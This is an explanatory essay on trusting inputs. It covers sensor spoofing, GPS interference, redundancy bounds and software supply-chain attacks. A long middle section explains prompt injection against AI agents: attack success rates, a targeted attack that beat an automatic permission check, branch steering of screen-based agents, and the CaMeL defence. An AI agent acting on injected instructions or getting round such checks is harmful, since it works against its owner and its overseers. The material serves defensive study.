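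For both sensors and AI agents, safety depends on a fact outside the input, such as how warm the room is or who wrote the sentence. A genuine input and a malicious one can be identical byte for byte, so a recogniser that accepts one has to accept the other. Engineers can only compare the input with other evidence or limit what a false input can do.

### From a temperature to a number

A simple electronic thermometer produces its reading in four steps.

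1. The air warms a thermistor, a piece of material whose electrical resistance depends on its temperature. It serves as the transducer, the part that turns the physical quantity into an electrical one.
2. A circuit turns the resistance into a voltage, then amplifies and filters it.
3. A converter measures the voltage at regular intervals and outputs a whole number each time.
4. Software looks up the number in a calibration table and reports "19".

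The match changes the physical quantity itself, though only in one spot. A strong radio transmitter near the circuit can add to the voltage in step 2. Someone with access to the wire after step 3 can replace the number. Cryptography solves only the last of these problems. If the sensor signs its readings, nobody can alter them on the way, but a sensor next to a match will sign a false reading.

Sound can make a motion sensor report movement that isn't happening. Phones and drones usually measure acceleration with a microscopic weight on silicon springs, and the chip detects how far the weight has moved. Sound at the springs' natural frequency moves the weight too. The converter that turns this signal into numbers measures it only at intervals, so a rapid vibration can look like steady or slow movement. Suppose it takes 1,000 measurements a second and the tone is exactly 5,000 hertz. Every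 measurement is then taken at the same point in the weight's swing, so the output is constant, as it would be if the device were really speeding up. At 5,001 hertz the output rises and falls once a second, as it would if the device were rocking slowly. A filter ahead of the converter can remove the tone, but software after the converter can't, because a real movement would produce the same numbers.

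### Lidar and the car that isn't there

Lidar, which many self-driving vehicles use, measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their reflections. A pulse travels to the object and back, so if it returns after t seconds, the distance is ct/2, where c is the speed of light. A pulse reflected by an object six metres away returns after 40 billionths of a second. The sensor fires in many directions to build up a cloud of points. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that an attacker can add points to this cloud because a false pulse arrives through the same physical channel as a real reflection, and the sensor accepts both.

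Detection software has to recognise an object in the points a LiDAR sensor returns, so a few false points are not enough to fake a car. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) tested this on Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system. The researchers replayed false signals from an earlier attack and from their own improved version, which injected more points. None produced a false obstacle. A real car about seven metres ahead covers a much wider angle and returns many more points than the injected signals did. According to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020), the same researchers claimed a 75% success rate for the attack model they developed next.

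*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports 100 evaluations with 10 to 200 false points, placed five to eight metres in front of the vehicle. An attempt counted as successful if the software detected an object that did not exist. The success rate was consistently high against all three lidar-only detectors with 60 points or more. The failure of blind replay in 2019 therefore probably had a lot to do with how few points the equipment could inject, and better equipment can inject more.

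Making a vehicle detect a false object or miss a real one does not always cause a crash, so the success rate of that step is not an accident rate. *SoK* (2025) traces the chain of errors for many attacks on autonomous vehicles. An attack that hides an object leads to a collision only if the lidar misses the object, the software that combines the sensors gives lidar the most weight, and the effect persists while the object is close. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) studies a roadside device that misleads a vehicle about its own position. It assumes that the vehicle follows a known route, as an autonomous bus does, and locates itself by lidar alone.

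### Satellite navigation

A GPS receiver also calculates its position from the arrival times of signals. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time of transmission. The receiver has to find three coordinates and the error in its own clock, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. A signal that arrives a millionth of a second late makes its satellite appear 300 metres farther away.

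Jamming drowns out satellite navigation signals with noise, so the receiver can no longer determine its position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, so the receiver reports a wrong position with no sign of a fault. Digital signatures on the satellites' messages can stop an attacker from inventing new messages, but an attacker can still record genuine ones and rebroadcast them late, because a signature covers a message's contents and not its arrival time.

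Interference is no longer rare. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 through September 2024. A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in one month. One figure is for events and the other is for flights, so together they don't show a trend. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, a November 2026 summary from the US government's auditor, concludes that the Federal Aviation Administration needs to do more to prevent such attacks.

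Jamming can be dangerous without deception. Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) describes a medical evacuation plane that crashed into mountains in New Mexico at night after a military jamming exercise knocked out its GPS.

### Five thermometers

The standard protection against a false reading is to measure the same thing several times. Suppose n sensors measure one temperature and an attacker can falsify at most f of them. If n is at least 2f + 1, the median reading lies between the lowest and highest unfalsified readings.

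This holds because, when n = 2f + 1 readings are sorted, the median has f readings on each side. If the median were higher than every honest reading, it and the f readings above it would all be false, making f + 1 false readings when the attacker controls only f. The same argument applies if the median is lower than every honest reading, and additional sensors only strengthen it.

With five thermometers the median can tolerate two false readings. Say the three honest thermometers read 19.0, 19.2 and 19.4 degrees.

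| False readings | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 19.4 | 31.5 |
| −10 and −10 | 19.0 | 7.5 |
| 19.3 and 50 | 19.3 | 25.4 |
| 50, 50 and 50 (the third replaces 19.4) | 50 | 37.6 |

An attacker who controls one thermometer can move the average to any value. An attacker who controls two can choose the median, but only within the 0.4 degrees by which the honest thermometers differ. That range is the residual exposure, and it hardly matters for a boiler. An attacker who controls three can set the median to any value.

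No rule could work with fewer sensors. Suppose two of four thermometers read 19 degrees and the other two read 50. The room may be at 19 degrees with two readings falsified upwards, or at 50 with two falsified downwards. The readings are the same in both cases, so any rule that gives the right answer in one gives the wrong answer in the other.

### Systems that change over time

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extend this kind of bound to moving systems, whose sensors may measure different things. The system's state at time t is a list of numbers x(t), such as a train's position and speed. It changes by a known rule, x(t+1) = Ax(t), and the sensors report

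y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t),

where A and C are known matrices and e(t) is whatever the attacker adds. The attacker can add any amount, but only to f sensors, which stay the same throughout. In this basic model the honest sensors have no noise.

The question is whether T rounds of readings are enough to work out the starting state, whatever the attacker does. The answer is yes exactly when, for every non-zero z,

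|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2f.

Here z is the difference between two possible starting states, and supp gives the set of sensors whose readings would differ. The condition requires any two starting states to produce different honest readings on more than 2f sensors at some point during the T rounds.

The reason is the same as with the four thermometers. If two states differ on only 2f sensors, the attacker can make their readings identical by falsifying half of those sensors in one state and the remaining half in the other. Conversely, if two states could both explain the same readings with at most f falsified sensors each, their honest readings would differ on at most 2f sensors, which the condition rules out.

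For example, suppose a train moves at constant speed and has three position sensors but no speedometer. Two states with different positions differ on all three sensors in the first round. If only their speeds differ, the readings match in the first round but differ on all three sensors in the second, because the positions are no longer the same. Since 3 is greater than 2 × 1, two rounds are enough to recover both position and speed even if one sensor gives false readings.

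Adding two speedometers gives the train five sensors, but it still cannot tolerate two false ones. Only the three position sensors can distinguish two states with the same speed and different positions, so an attacker who falsifies two of those sensors can hide where the train is. The number of sensors therefore sets only an upper limit on how many false ones the train can tolerate. An attacker who controls at least half of the sensors always defeats the method, and sometimes controlling fewer is enough.

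### One transmitter, many receivers

Both results assume that the attacker can falsify only a minority of the sensors. That is reasonable for thermometers in different places, which an attacker would have to heat one by one, but not for five GPS receivers on one aircraft. A transmitter strong enough to spoof one receiver will usually reach the other four, so f is 5 and the median position is false too.

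A single transmitter can have a much greater reach than that. HEXBIRD's *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026* found that about 80 aircraft lost GPS during the same 19 minutes, and traced the interference to a source at sea level north of the Dutch island of Texel. These aircraft lost the signal rather than receiving a false position, but the episode shows that the number of receivers can matter little when one source interferes with all of them.

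How hard a set of sensors is to mislead depends on how many separate things an attacker would have to do. Sensors that share a physical channel should therefore count as one, or nearly one. An aircraft that combines GPS with motion sensors, a pressure altimeter and ground-based radio beacons is harder to mislead than one with a dozen GPS receivers, because no single transmitter affects all of its sensors. The added sensors have their own weaknesses. For example, position estimates from motion sensors drift over time, and sound can disturb the sensors themselves.

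Extra receivers on the same channel have one use, which is to detect false satellite signals that all come from one antenna. These signals travel the same path to any given receiver, so they arrive with the same delay. The receiver attributes a delay common to all satellites to an error in its own clock, so every receiver computes the same position, wherever it is. Two receivers 30 metres apart on an aircraft would report the same position, which could not happen with real satellites in different parts of the sky. The crew would know that the signals were false but would still not know the aircraft's true position.

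### Prompt injection

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to do and has tools for tasks such as reading mail, opening web pages or running commands. The model receives a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) containing the developer's instructions, the owner's request and whatever text the agent has fetched. The model then produces more text, and the surrounding program carries out any tool calls in it.

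In prompt injection, an attacker inserts text into that sequence that leads the agent to do something its owner did not want. Direct injection comes from the person typing to the model. Indirect injection arrives in an email, web page or file that the agent reads for someone else, and it matters more here because the victim may never see the text.

Databases once had a similar problem with SQL, which programmers can solve by sending the query first, with gaps in it, and the data separately. Nothing in the data can then become part of the query. Language models have no such separation. The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, quoted in Willison (2025), point out that no mechanism exists to mark a token's privileges. Developers can put markers around untrusted text and train the model to ignore instructions inside them. But attackers can imitate the markers, and even when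 a program strips out the imitations, training only makes the model more likely to ignore instructions inside the real ones and can't guarantee that it will.

### How often it works

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent public test, a competition run with several AI companies and the US and UK governments' AI institutes. In each of 41 scenarios, the attacker controlled one piece of text, such as an email in the inbox of an agent checking for urgent messages. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

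These attackers could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers often lack. But they had only a single turn, so they could not adapt as the agent worked. Dziemian and colleagues call the attack success rates they measured an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. They also found that successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

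An attack's success rate per attempt means little without the number of attempts an attacker can make. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives later figures. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Opus 4.6. The tests differ, so their rates can be compared only within the same test.

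| Model and test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| | 10 | 33.6% |
| | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, constrained coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 5.5% |
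| Opus 5, Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 2.0% |

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. For Opus 4.5, with p = 4.7%, this gives 38% after ten attempts and over 99% after a hundred. The measured rate after a hundred attempts is 63%, so persistence helps attackers a great deal, but much less than the formula predicts. The formula probably overestimates because attacks soon succeed in some scenarios and rarely or never in others.

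Attacks on the same model succeeded in 0.5% of attempts in the competition and 4.7% in Gray Swan's benchmark. The competition counted every failed draft by participants of mixed ability, while the benchmark used attacks that Gray Swan considered very strong. The success rate therefore depends on the attackers as well as the model.

This makes a score of zero hard to interpret. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 browser test scenarios. Anthropic has designed its browser tests to be demanding, with an adaptive attacker that gets 100 attempts in each environment. But *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how little a zero can mean. Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm to test a mode of its coding agent in which an automatic check replaces requests for the user's permission. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times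 each, and no attack worked. Researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample.

The 720 runs sampled only the attacks that the firm had thought of. If they had been a random sample of all attacks, the firm could have been 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.4%. Rehberger arranged the agent's surroundings so that ordinary problem-solving led to the harm, without any instruction to do something harmful. A model that perfectly recognised hostile instructions might therefore still have gone wrong.

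Other companies publish less. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports OpenAI's October figures of 99.99% robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. A VentureBeat comparison of documents from spring 2026 found that Anthropic published results for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score based on known attacks, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including a Gemini 4 model. PromptArmor is a security vendor, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

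### Keeping the plan away from the content

Engineers can design an agent so that the model making decisions never reads untrusted text, instead of training that model to resist attacks. Google DeepMind's CaMeL is the best-known such design. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and gives an example in which the agent's owner wants to message Bob about a meeting and Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel.

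1. A privileged model reads only the owner's request. It writes a short program: fetch the channel's messages, extract Bob's address from them, and send that address the text "Meeting at 3pm".
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the messages.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a label recording where it came from and who may read it.
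5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which allows or refuses the action.

Suppose an attacker has posted a message telling the agent to delete the owner's files. Even if the message completely deceives the quarantined model, that model can only return a value for the address. The program contains no step that deletes files, and nothing in the channel can add one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control flow integrity, which means that the planner alone fixes which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions, however persuasive the attacker is.

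The attacker can still post a false address for Bob. Unless the policy stops it, the plan will run as written and send the message to the wrong person. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example policies forbids sending a direct message to a recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. That would block the false address but also the real one, because both come from the same channel and carry the same label. The owner would have to supply the address or approve it. A label records where a value came from, but neither a label nor a grammar can establish whether the value is true.

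CaMeL in effect uses the quarantined model as a sensor. The model outputs a value about the outside world, and the rest of the system must be safe even if an attacker chose that value. A false price in a trade creates the same problem.

### What the separation costs

How much usefulness an agent loses to a defense against injection attacks depends on the task. In the AgentDojo benchmark, agents use well-defined tools, such as one for sending email. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the CaMeL defense stops nearly all the benchmark's injection attacks with comparable task performance.

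Agents that operate a computer through its screen lose much more. They normally look at the screen after every click to decide what to do next, which a planner that must not see untrusted content can't do. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write instructions for every contingency in advance, such as a cookie notice appearing. These plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. Some smaller open models improved by up to 19% with it.

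Policies are also harder to write for a screen. A policy can refer to "send email to this address", which has a clear meaning, but "click at this point" may log the owner in or delete their data, depending on what is there. Foerster and colleagues therefore tested the design without policies and found an attack they call branch steering. The attacker can't add a step to the plan, but can cause the quarantined model to misinterpret the screen, so that the plan takes the branch the attacker wants. For instance, an advertisement that imitates a cookie notice can get the agent to click through to a malicious site.

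They considered two redundancy checks. One compares the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and the other uses a second model as a cross-check. They also built attacks that show the limits of each, and they expect any such defence for screen-based agents to be probabilistic. This is the same problem as with GPS, because a single web page supplies the screenshot, the code and the input to both models.

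Dziemian and colleagues' results suggest that adding more models would help less than the 2f + 1 rule implies. Of the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked when they reran them on each of the other models. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Five voting models are therefore less independent than five thermometers. Their errors are only partly shared, though, since none of the attacks that had beaten one open model, Qwen3 VL, worked on Opus 4.5.

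Some work is impossible under strict separation. If the owner says "do whatever the tasks in this email require", the untrusted text specifies the actions, and a planner that can't read the email can't plan them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans inherit features of Python that make it hard to guarantee in advance where information will flow. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension addresses part of this by checking each plan before it runs. It can prove, for example, that a plan never isolates a computer from the network without approval. To keep the analysis finite, it assumes that any loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

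### Eliminated or only contained

Some developers hope to eliminate the problem through training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker, trained through self-play, that helps OpenAI find and fix weaknesses before release. OpenAI says its latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Anthropic reports that, in its agent safety tests, Opus 5's largest improvement over Opus 4.8 was in resistance to prompt injection. Lower attack success rates on comparable tests are real progress, and an attacker who needs a thousand attempts is easier to notice than one who needs ten.

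Schneier and Raghavan think language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because of how they work, and that every proposed solution gives attackers another way in. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has accepted that the problem may never be fully solved. More training may not reliably help. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

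Tokens carry no mark of privilege, which is a strong argument for the knowledge reading of "irreducible", that nobody can guarantee a model's resistance by pointing to its design. It doesn't establish the flaw reading, that every future model will have an attack that works. For current models, the evidence for the flaw reading is mostly empirical and fairly strong. Every model in the competition failed at least sometimes, and Rehberger succeeded soon after a test had found nothing.

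Schneier and Raghavan's objection that separate models double the attack surface seems weak against CaMeL. Of its two models, the one that reads hostile text has no tools, and the one that writes the plan doesn't read hostile text. The design eliminates injected actions if its assumptions hold, including that the owner's request and certain tools are trustworthy and that the interpreter works correctly. The isolation of ordinary software depends on similar assumptions. CaMeL can't eliminate false content in the values that the plan uses, or in a summary that the owner reads and believes.

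Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "prompt injection" covers. The term can mean that a stranger's text adds actions to the agent's plan, which a known design prevents, with drawbacks that are small for some tasks and large for others. It can also mean that the text influences the outcome in any way, which is unavoidable for any agent that uses the text.

Most agents in use have no such separation, so their owners must decide what to trust them with. Willison (2026), commenting on 6,000 failed attempts to attack one agent, agrees that training has made these attacks much harder. He still advises against using an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed. This advice is sensible but rather restrictive, since paying a bill and sending an email are both hard to undo.

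## Updates and trade, which rely on what another party supplies

Installing an update is also hard to undo, because the new software controls what the device does next, including whether it accepts a correction. A thermostat needs updates to fix the flaws it shipped with, but updating gives outsiders a built-in way to replace its code. An attacker who controls the update channel can take over the device without exploiting a parser bug or faking a temperature reading.

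Delaying updates and installing them promptly can both expose users to attack. In 2021 researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used Log4j logging library. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) cites measurements showing that attackers kept exploiting it for years. On March 31, 2026, an attacker used a maintainer's compromised account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript library, putting those who updated promptly at risk.

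Waiting a little before installing a new release may be the best compromise for most users. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. Refusing any release less than a day old would have blocked 36 of the 41 malicious releases. But genuine fixes would also have arrived a day late, and waiting only helps if somebody else examines the release in the meantime.

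Stricter rules about origin can block legitimate releases, and attackers can often satisfy them. An optional setting in pnpm, a program that downloads JavaScript packages, blocks a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than that of an earlier release. When Santos-Grueiro tested this on the 1,000 most downloaded packages, 16 failed to install, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. The setting flagged 17 of the malicious releases, but attackers could have avoided detection for 15 of those by adding the missing evidence. None of the variants that Santos-Grueiro tested could distinguish a recent hand-published fix from an attack.

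The dilemma is weaker for very small programs, though few useful products are that simple. The ten-wire calculator could do without updates, since its proof leaves little to fix.

### From source code to installation

A signed update for the thermostat goes through four steps.

1. Source: the maker's programmers write and review the code, and add libraries that other people wrote.
2. Build: a server compiles all of this into one file that the thermostat can run.
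3. Signature: the maker computes a hash of the file (a short fingerprint that changes if any byte does) and signs it with a private key.
4. Installation: the thermostat checks the signature with the matching public key, which it has had since the factory, and replaces its software.

The signature protects the file from step 3 onwards. Someone who breaks into the download server or rewrites the thermostat's memory card can't get their own file installed without the private key. They could still supply an old version with a known flaw, because its signature remains valid, so the thermostat should also refuse any version older than the one it is running. But signing doesn't protect the first two steps, where the SolarWinds and XZ attackers entered.

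Attackers compromised the build step of Orion, network-management software sold by SolarWinds. Their malware waited for the compiler to start and then rewrote a source file, according to Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*. The code in the company's repository was clean, and the company signed the resulting software as usual. Enyedi estimates that roughly 18,000 organisations, including several US federal agencies, downloaded the malicious updates.

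The XZ attacker entered at the source step. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools maintained by volunteers, and nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depend on its libraries, directly or indirectly. The attacker joined as a contributor, slowly gained the project's trust and the right to make changes, then hid a backdoor in test files and altered the build scripts to activate it. The backdoor targeted sshd, the program that handles remote logins on Linux, and would have let the attacker run commands without logging in. The attacker didn't need to forge a signature because the project had given them the authority to publish.

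Waiting a day to install updates would not have stopped the SolarWinds or XZ attacks. The SolarWinds updates circulated for months before anyone noticed the attack, and the XZ backdoor for about five weeks.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of free JavaScript libraries on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. An automated workflow on GitHub builds each release and publishes it with a short-lived credential. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) describes how an attacker took over this workflow without stealing anyone's npm password or token.

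On May 10, 2026, the attacker proposed a harmless-looking change to the project. GitHub automatically ran code from the proposal, and a misconfigured workflow let that code put malware in a cache of build files that the release workflow also used. When the maintainers merged unrelated changes the next day, the release workflow loaded the cache, and the malware took the publishing credential from memory. It published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes.

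Outside researchers noticed the malware within about 20 minutes. TanStack has acknowledged that detection could have taken far longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken some tests. Meanwhile, the malware stole passwords and keys from computers that installed the packages and used them to infect other packages. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) counts at least 169 affected packages by the following day.

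NVD's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that the attacker published under the project's legitimate identity without modifying the publishing workflow. NewMaxx reports that the malicious releases carried attestations, which are signed records of the workflow that built a release. These records were accurate because TanStack's workflow had built the malware.

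A valid signature proves that someone or something with access to the key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the code is safe to run. Checking signatures therefore could not show that the compromised SolarWinds, XZ and TanStack releases were unsafe. Signing is still worthwhile, because without it anyone on the network between the maker and the user could replace the file.

### Thompson's compiler

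Reading the source code isn't enough to find out whether an update is safe, as Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, traces the idea to a 1974 security study by Paul Karger and Roger Schell.

1. The attacker adds two rules to a compiler's source code. When it compiles the login program, it inserts a secret password. When it compiles a compiler, it inserts both rules.
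2. The attacker compiles this source to get a malicious compiler.
3. The attacker deletes the two rules from the source.
4. Anyone who now compiles the clean source with the malicious compiler gets another malicious compiler.

From then on, every new generation of the compiler contains the backdoor, although no source file does. Thompson built a prototype. The attack depends on the compiler recognising its own source code, so a large enough change to that source could stop the backdoor from being passed on.

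Malka and colleagues avoided this problem by using a different tool, GNU strip, which removes debugging information and similar data from finished programs and so doesn't process source code. NixOS, a version of Linux, builds itself from a small starter set of ready-made programs and runs strip on nearly everything it builds, including each new copy of strip. The researchers replaced the starter copy with one that adds a hidden payload to every program it processes, then built a complete graphical installer from unmodified source. Of the 3,791 programs they could run from the command line, all carried the payload except Firefox, whose build instructions skip strip. All the functional tests passed.

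The experiment shows that one altered file can be enough to compromise almost an entire operating system. It isn't evidence that such attacks are common, because the researchers worked on their own copy and few other implementations are on record.

### Four replies, and what each still trusts

A build is reproducible if the same source, compiled in the same defined environment, always gives an identical file. Many builds don't, for mundane reasons such as a timestamp in the output, which *Lila* (2026) lists among the usual causes. Once these causes are removed, independent people can rebuild the program and compare their files with the maker's. Rebuilding Orion on a clean machine would have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, but outsiders could not have done this because Orion's source was not public. The XZ backdoor was in the released files, so a rebuild from them would have matched perfectly.

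Reproducibility helps only if somebody rebuilds the software. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that very few independent verifiers exist, even though much important software is already reproducible. F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, compares some developers' files with its own builds. But according to *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026), no independent party yet checks the apps that F-Droid builds itself.

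If everyone rebuilds with the same malicious compiler, the results will also match. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling addresses this with a second compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler file, s its published source, and T another compiler that can compile s. In the simplest case, A is supposed to be the result of compiling s with an earlier copy of itself.

1. Compile s with T to get B.
2. Compile s again, this time with B, to get C.
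3. Compare C with A, byte for byte.

A and B will be different files, because T generates different machine code. But if A matches s, both behave as s specifies, so they must produce the same output when they compile s. A produces A itself and B produces C, so A and C must be identical. If A contains a backdoor that isn't in s, C will lack it, so the two will differ. The compiler must be deterministic for this to work. T can contain a backdoor of its own, as long as it doesn't affect this result. Wheeler gave a machine-checked proof and used the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and very widely used, and a small one that had been deliberately corrupted.

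Diverse double-compiling would miss the malicious `strip` utility if both sides of the comparison used it, so more than the compiler has to differ between them. This is consistent with Wheeler's proof, which assumes a trustworthy environment for the test.

Bootstrappable builds reduce the number of ready-made programs that a system starts from. Malka and colleagues cite GNU Guix, another Linux system. Guix has reduced its starter set to a few hundred bytes, which an expert can check by hand, and builds its other tools from readable source.

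Public logs address a different danger, that an attacker with a stolen key sends one victim a special version of an update. Sigstore, a signing service, records signatures in a log that anyone can read. If devices reject any update that isn't in such a log, the attacker has to leave public evidence.

| Reply | What it removes | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible builds | reliance on one build machine | the source, and any tools that all the rebuilders share |
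| Diverse double-compiling | reliance on the suspected compiler | the source, the second compiler, the test environment and the comparison |
| Bootstrappable builds | most ready-made programs in the starter set | the source, and the machine that runs the first build |
| Public logs | secret releases to chosen victims | the log's operator, and whoever watches the log |

The first three replies show that a program matches its source, so their value depends on how well someone reviews that source. They would still make an attacker's job much harder, because malicious code would have to appear in the source, where anyone could find it.

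### Requiring several signatures

A maker can also require more than one person to approve each release. If an update needs k signatures out of n, and an attacker has an independent chance p of compromising each signer, the chance of a forged update is

P = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i signers from n. With p = 5%, a single signer fails 5% of the time. For three of five, the chance that the attacker gets exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. Adding the chances of four and five brings the total to 0.116%.

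Requiring more signatures also makes it easier to block an update, which matters when the update fixes a flaw. The last column shows the chance that too few signers are available if each is independently unavailable 5% of the time.

| Signatures needed | Forged update | Blocked update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| any 1 of 7 | 30% | almost 0 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
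| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |
| 7 of 10 | 0.000008% | 0.10% |

TanStack is a real example of the second row. devtake reports that seven people could publish its packages, and that an attacker needed stolen credentials from only one of them. Adding publishers without raising the number who must approve a release makes a project less safe.

All these figures assume that the signers are independent. If the five signers in a three-of-five scheme keep their keys on the same brand of device, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker can compromise the whole brand, the chance of a forged update is 1% + 99% × 0.116%, or about 1.1%. That is almost ten times the figure for independent signers. Moving to seven of ten with the same brand only reduces it to 1.0%. Keeping five signers but spreading them across three brands, with at most two signers on each, reduces it to about 0.4% if each brand has its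 own 1% risk.

### The KelpDAO bridge

Trade between computer systems similarly relies on another party's statements. KelpDAO issues a cryptocurrency token called rsETH, which people use on several blockchains. A blockchain is a shared ledger with no built-in way to check what happens on other blockchains. KelpDAO's bridge therefore held rsETH in a contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) on Ethereum and released tokens when it received a message that someone had locked the same amount on another blockchain.

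KelpDAO's bridge used a messaging system from LayerZero, in which each application chooses the verifiers that must confirm a message. The bridge had previously required two verifiers but now required one, which LayerZero operated. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) describes what followed.

1. On March 6, 2026, an attacker tricked a LayerZero developer into downloading malicious code and stole the developer's session keys, which keep a user logged in.
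2. The attacker used these to reach two servers that told the verifier what was happening on other blockchains, and altered the programs running on them. They now gave false answers to the verifier and correct ones to LayerZero's monitoring tools.
3. On April 18 the attacker flooded the verifier's outside data sources with traffic until it relied on the two altered servers alone.
4. About an hour later the verifier signed a message about a transfer that had never happened, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

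LayerZero and two security firms attribute the attack to North Korea. The attacker never obtained the verifier's signing keys. The contract correctly checked a genuine signature, and Runtime Verification's *Correctness Is Not Optional* says that every audited on-chain component worked exactly as specified. The audit covered the contract's code, but the number of verifiers was a setting. OpenZeppelin, which audits such contracts, says audits do not typically examine settings like this or the servers behind them.

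A proof of the contract would have had the same gap unless it covered the verifier. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) argues for a formal model of the whole system that includes each outside party and what happens if an attacker takes it over. The company sells this kind of work, but the argument seems right, since even a crude model would have shown that one compromised verifier could empty the bridge.

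LayerZero had tried to avoid relying on one source of data. Its first account, *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), called the two altered servers independent because they ran on separate clusters with no direct connection. But the attacker reached both through one developer's session keys. The verifier also used outside sources, but when these stopped responding it continued without them. If it had stopped signing until they recovered, the flood of traffic would have temporarily stopped the bridge, and the money would probably not have moved. LayerZero now requires several independent sources to agree.

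A second verifier would probably have prevented the loss, as long as it read the other blockchain from different servers. If it had used the same servers, it would have signed the same false message.

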